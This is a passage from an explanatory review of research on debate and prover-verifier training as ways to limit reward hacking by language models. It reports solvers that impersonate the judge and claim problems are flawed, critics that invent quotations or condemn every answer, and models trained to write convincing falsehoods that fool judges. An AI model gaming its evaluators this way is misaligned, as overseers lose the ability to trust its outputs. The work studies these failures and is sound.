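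On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate transcripts. Consultants trained the same way became more persuasive, winning about half of the verdicts instead of 36%, but they did not make the judge more accurate.

During training, debaters nearly doubled the amount of text they quoted from the story. By the end of training, 98% of what consultants quoted in their second speech repeated their first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the models with a second judge, GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Debaters' success with one judge correlated closely with their success with the other (0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that consultants had partly learned to exploit one particular judge.

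Rebuttal, which is central to Irving's case for debate, seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% with side-by-side speeches from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Single-turn debates, which had no rebuttals, worked as well as two-turn debates. With a single consultant the judge was right 68% of the time, so most of debate's advantage came from seeing the evidence for both sides.

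The researchers assigned the answers that the debaters defended, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate training makes a model answer more questions correctly. It also didn't test a judge that reasons less well than the debaters, because the judge was a more capable model whose only disadvantage was not having the story.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make solutions easier to check, with no opponent in the room. They used grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family, and repeated two steps:

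1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. They trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for solutions that were right and convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earned reward for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.

The verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, so unlike a fixed judge, it could learn to detect new tricks. But both steps need an answer key, so the method does not directly apply to questions whose answers nobody knows.

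The researchers also asked people with limited time to check the solutions. A model's solutions became harder to check when it was trained only to get the right answer. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. This happened because the training did not reward clarity. It was not reward hacking, since no judge had given the rewards.

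As training with a verifier progressed, people judged the helpful (correct) solutions more accurately and the sneaky (incorrect) ones less accurately. A growing willingness to accept tidy solutions could explain part of both changes, since accepting more solutions raises accuracy on correct ones and lowers it on incorrect ones. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small model were also clearer to people. The training also produces a model that is good at writing plausible falsehoods.

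Kirchner's method made solutions clearer but less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, against 80% for training on correctness alone. They propose training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In their test with small models, the rewritten solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own solutions and 22.3% for a version of Kirchner's method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

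### A solver and a critic trained together

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the most direct test so far of whether debate prevents reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics questions, without access to the answers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and could solve about 67% of the test questions itself. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon exceeded it.

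One model played both sides, under different instructions:

1. The solver thinks in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, thinks in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the remainder.

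For comparison, the researchers trained one solver on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another on the answer key. These were the highest accuracies on questions outside the training set:

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge alone and the answer key, or about 45%. This share is uncertain because only one run used the answer key. It would have been 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The result for the judge alone pools three runs, and the result for debate pools four. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher than that of the judge alone, but warn that the calculation is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the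 same question as independent.

The behavior after the peak matters more than the two points. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy declined while its reward kept rising and the judge's MCC fell. The researchers needed the answer key to find the 72.6% peak. On a task with no key, a developer would see the reward rising, have no reason to stop, and end up with a worse model than the table shows. With a critic, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, so training for too long did little harm.

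The solver without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not learn to write impersonating comments, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

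Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking. Asking the solver to write short numbered steps, so the judge could check each one, led to a lower peak and then a faster decline. The second result is weak and ambiguous evidence against decomposition, since the researchers suspect that the format distracted the solver from the mathematics.

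In some runs, Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. The reward soon overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy recovered to about the usual level. The researchers say this is a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to train away than a tendency the model has already learned. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that models already badly misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge instead of competing.

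### What happened without a word limit

These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's critiques. The judge tended to favor whoever wrote more, so in early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and longer, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think training through debate will probably lead to judge hacking without some such restriction.

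Under the 150-word limit, a critic may be unable to explain a subtle error in a long proof, and then it can't stop the judge from rewarding the proof. The limit also did not make the critic honest. Its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end. Instead, it pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of questions, such as whether a number had to be real.

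Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept some dishonesty. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts, and they plan to keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic after training. That is reasonable if the aim is a better solver, but someone who wanted help judging an answer could not safely rely on a critic trained this way.

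A stronger critic may not solve the problem either. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic alone, using the answer key, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may change its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from it. Saunders had found a gap between what a model could detect and what it wrote in a critique. This experiment showed a further gap between what the critic could work out and its ability to move the judge to the right verdict.

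A rebuttal from the solver can help when the judge is weak. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these falsehoods. Letting the solver respond kept the judge's MCC steadier and raised accuracy to nearly the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

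### A critic that exploited the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with one by Wells, Velja and others (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The solver's accuracy rose in that study too, but the judge got worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

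A solver can learn from such a judge because training needs only a dependable difference between how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. Suppose the critic's attacks cut acceptance of right answers from 90% to 30%, and of wrong ones from 40% to 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but it still accepts them three times as often as wrong ones, so right answers still bring the solver more reward on average. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the difference would vanish and the solver would stop learning.

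Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome mainly to the difficulty of the questions. Wells's model could already solve most of them, and judging the solutions was also easy, so the researchers had to handicap the model by cutting its reasoning short. When there are few real errors to find, training is more likely to reward a critic for bluster. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because judge hacking was faster and more extreme with the weaker of the two judges that Wells and colleagues tried, even though judging was harder for it.

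In side experiments, the DeepMind team saw the critic exploit the judge when they removed the word limit, and also when they weakened the judge. Wells's critic could write several hundred words per turn, and the judge in the most extreme case was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Long turns and a weak judge would explain Wells's result, so easy questions need not be the cause. Repeating Wells's experiment with a 100-word limit would directly test the effect of length.

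The two studies also disagree less than their summaries suggest. In both, training with a critic improved the solver, but they differ on whether the judge's verdicts stayed reliable. That difference matters most to anyone who wants to use the verdicts.

### Whether the critic needs training

If a fixed critic works as well as a trained one, developers could avoid most of these problems. Dewi Gould and others at the research group Arcadia Alignment examined this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. They did not train any model, but picking the solutions that the judge rated highest imitates the effect of training the solver, and picking the most damaging critiques imitates the effect of training the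 critic.

On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's rating alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. But selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy on average. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

In one of the programming examples, a critique won with a wrong calculation. The task was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. A wrong solution used a formula that gives 6 steps for a center with two neighbors. A weak critique also gave 6 as the answer and described the match as accidental, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The most damaging critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The true answer is 5, because it takes one step to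 go from the center to the first neighbor and an average of four more to reach the other. The critique was right that the formula fails, but the judge did not notice the error in its decisive calculation. Selecting critiques by the judge's verdict rewards this kind of critique as much as a sound one.

The DeepMind researchers reached the opposite conclusion about fixed critics. In their preliminary runs, using a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than using no critic, or worse. The difference may be due to Arcadia's method. Selecting among 50 solutions can only find tricks that the model already uses fairly often. A trick that appears once in 1,000 answers has about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 50, but training can make it common within a few hundred steps. Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new questions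 more easily than learning mathematics did. Arcadia's method can't reproduce this effect because it treats each question separately.

Arcadia's critics also had no private reasoning. They often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which made the judge suspicious of the real one too. The experiment used so few questions that it could have missed a modest benefit from a better critic, and Arcadia calls its results on this point inconclusive. DeepMind's evidence is also weak because it comes from preliminary runs. The evidence so far suggests that having a critic usually helps, but nobody has yet established how much more it helps to train the critic.

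### Tasks without an answer key

In all of these studies, the questions had checkable answers, and the verdicts used in training came from models rather than people. Human judges may fall for different tricks, and only Kirchner's team tested the trained models' output on people.

Researchers could measure reward hacking because the tasks had answer keys, but developers most need debate for tasks without them, such as open-ended research. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones in those tasks than in mathematics. Even in mathematics, their scores depend only on the final answer, so a solver could get full credit despite faulty reasoning.

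For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful model that is kept out of the training. However, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on the verdicts of judges that reason before deciding learned to write adversarial outputs, which earn high ratings by exploiting the judge. These outputs also scored well with a separate "gold-standard" judge and on Arena-Hard, a widely used test graded by a model. A developer who used a second model to check for reward hacking could therefore see reward and apparent quality rise together and wrongly conclude that the model was not reward hacking.
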